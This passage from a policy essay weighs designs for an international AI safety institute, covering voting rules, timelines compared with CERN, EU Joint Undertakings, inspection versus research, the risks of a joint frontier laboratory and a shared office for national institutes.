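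| Rule | Germany's share of votes | Estonia's share of votes | Fewest states that could block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 4% | 4% | 9 |
| Half equal, half by contribution | 12.2% | 2.1% | 4 |
| By contribution only | 20.4% | 0.17% | 2 |

Small states gain from equal votes, but large contributors will object that others can spend their money. If votes followed contributions alone, Germany and the UK could together block any decision, and Estonia would have little reason to send a delegate. The mixed rule seems a reasonable compromise for a laboratory that costs billions, but equal votes would probably be acceptable for a testing body that costs Germany €49 million a year.

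Members should not vote on the institute's findings under any voting rule. If they could vote on whether a model had failed a test, the country where the model's developer is based would have a strong incentive to seek other members' votes. Petropoulos and colleagues would confine political representatives to strategy and major decisions, and that limit should also keep them from deciding test results. Members could decide which subjects the institute studies and how much it spends, and leave the conclusions to its scientists.

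### Years to build, weeks in the lead

CERN's founders moved quickly by diplomatic standards. Seifert traces the stages in *All sounds good except when you look*. After de Broglie's proposal in December 1949, winning UNESCO's backing took five months, signing the provisional agreement took another 21, and settling the site, the money and the convention took another 16. Ratification and construction followed, and CERN's first accelerator started up in August 1957, seven years and eight months after the proposal.

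Leading AI companies now replace their best models about every three months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 by early September. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra in September, and by 1 December the UK institute had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. If two equally good companies took turns at this pace, each new model would lead for about six weeks. The lead would switch between them more than 60 times in the time CERN took to get its first accelerator running.

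Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking to save time, because this type of EU body can combine public and private money and does not need a new treaty. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, is a Joint Undertaking and became operational ten months after the Commission proposed it in January 2018. However, its first supercomputer did not open until 2021, and it had only 36 staff by the end of 2023. EuroHPC attributed its recruitment trouble to a shortage of administrators and difficulty finding specialists. A Joint Undertaking can save years of negotiation, but a new institute would still have to build facilities and hire staff.

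A Joint Undertaking would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation like CERN, but it would also give members outside the EU less secure seats. They would join through their association with EU research programmes and could lose their seats if that association lapsed, as Switzerland did at EuroHPC in 2021. The founders could start with a Joint Undertaking and negotiate a treaty later, if the non-EU members accepted the risk in the meantime.

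How much a delay matters depends on the task. Test sets in a local language will still be useful in five years, and so will tools for verifying an agreement that governments have yet to negotiate. Basic research on how models work can also wait for a well-designed institute. But an institute that opens in 2031 cannot test a model due for release next month or investigate an incident while the records are fresh. Delay matters most for an institute meant to compete at the frontier. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will be 64 to 125 times larger after three years, and a training centre sized for today's runs would be far too small if it opened then.

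Waiting also increases the number of developers an institute would have to monitor. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that costs $700 million to train today would cost $7 million in four years, and hundreds of organisations could afford one. An institute that opened then would be too late to monitor the first dangerous models. It could still help with defence and find out which safeguards work on models that many organisations can train.

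Founders could shorten the wait by hiring people before they build anything. A small staff could rent computing power, work on open-weight models and take over pre-release tests as companies grant access. The institute would then be useful in its first year, and the members could decide about buying machines once they knew what the researchers lacked.

### Should inspection come first?

Some critics think AI governance needs enforcement more than it needs research. The Hugging Face attack supports their view, because it involved failures of basic computer security. OpenAI already employed people who understood such precautions, and another research institute could not have made the company follow them. The critics want governments to agree on what no developer may do, and then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They cite the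 agreements to protect the ozone layer, in which countries signed a general convention in 1985 and added specific limits on chemicals two years later.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. AI has no equally good measure of danger. Inspectors could check how much compute a training run used, but a smaller run can produce a dangerous model if training methods improve. They could test the finished model, but the Network's joint exercises showed that small differences in testing method could change the score. If a government fined a company based on such a test, the company's lawyers would challenge the method, with some justification.

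Governments also find inspections harder to accept than research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that states fear inspectors will expose secrets to rivals, and that negotiations on verification often fail. The treaty banning biological weapons has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectorate. A government that postponed research until an AI inspectorate existed might wait decades.

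The critics are right, however, that some duties can be enforced without further research. An inspector can check today whether a company keeps complete logs, isolates its dangerous tests and can shut its agents down. National regulators could start with these duties while researchers improve the tests for dangerous abilities. This would answer the objection better than choosing between the two bodies.

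A joint research institute might make countries more willing to accept inspection. In the Future of Life Institute's plan, the joint facility would share its models under the inspection agency's supervision, and only countries that accepted rules on safe computing could import large numbers of chips. This would give countries something in return for letting inspectors in. But the United States already has most of the chips and controls much of the trade in them, so the plan works only if the United States applies the same conditions to itself.

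### Would a joint laboratory add to the danger?

A laboratory that trains frontier models could speed up the race it was meant to make safer. Petropoulos and colleagues want their proposed laboratory to eventually be able to extend the abilities of the world's most advanced systems, and existing companies might respond by releasing models sooner. The laboratory, with staff from many countries, would also be another place from which spies could steal model weights.

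Brundage replies that combining the leading projects would slow the race. Several companies are now so close that any of them could lose its position by stopping for six months to solve a safety problem. A single project far ahead of the rest could stop without losing its lead. This argument is sound if the leaders merge, but a European laboratory that began without them would just add another competitor. Brundage's plan depends on companies joining, and he acknowledges that the incentives need more work.

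A merged project would create a new danger, because whoever gained control of it would control the most powerful AI in the world. Brundage therefore wants strong protection for whistleblowers and regular security tests in which outsiders try to break in. He also suggests dividing technical secrets among the staff, so that one thief or defector could take only some of them. He concedes that too much secrecy inside the project could prevent the rest of the world from trusting it.

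The European design has partial safeguards. The institution would set stricter security rules as its models crossed defined levels of ability, and the members' board would have to approve major releases. It would also reserve a quarter of its budget for fundamental research. If computing were divided in the same proportion, that research would get 50,000 of the 200,000 superchips, 25 times as many as the testing body described earlier would have. But up to 150,000 would remain for other work, including training more capable models. Whether the laboratory made AI safer overall would depend on whether its competitors adopted its methods, which nobody can guarantee.

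An institute limited to testing and safety research would avoid most of this objection. Its tests would still help developers somewhat, but that risk seems acceptable if the institute keeps its most sensitive methods private, because companies already run many such tests themselves.

### Would linked national institutes be quicker?

Governments could also expand the institutes they already have and connect them more closely. National institutes have had an easier start than international bodies. Petropoulos and colleagues praise the UK institute as "a startup within government" that quickly overcame bureaucratic obstacles, and say the EU's AI Office struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff.

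The current Network offers weaker support for this approach because it has been slow to produce guidance and each member still negotiates its own access. Countries without an institute depend on what the others choose to publish. Each national institute also answers to its government, which may not want to announce that the country's leading model is dangerous.

Much of this could improve without a new laboratory. The members could give the Network a permanent office that runs joint tests, maintains shared tools and negotiates a single access agreement for all members. An office of 50 people at €200,000 each would cost €10 million a year. Split among the ten members, that is €1 million each, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the UK institute's budget. The institutes might be able to set up the office by written agreement, and national teams could lend it staff. Countries outside the Network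 could also send people, so researchers from Indonesia, for instance, could take part without their country first having to build an institute.

Such an office would be easier to close than CERN, because any member could stop paying when its government changed. If its decisions had to be unanimous, the United States could block a request for access to an American model. The other members could avoid this by letting a smaller group act alone, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests for urgent risks. A company could still refuse that group, but it would risk losing more business than by refusing Britain alone.
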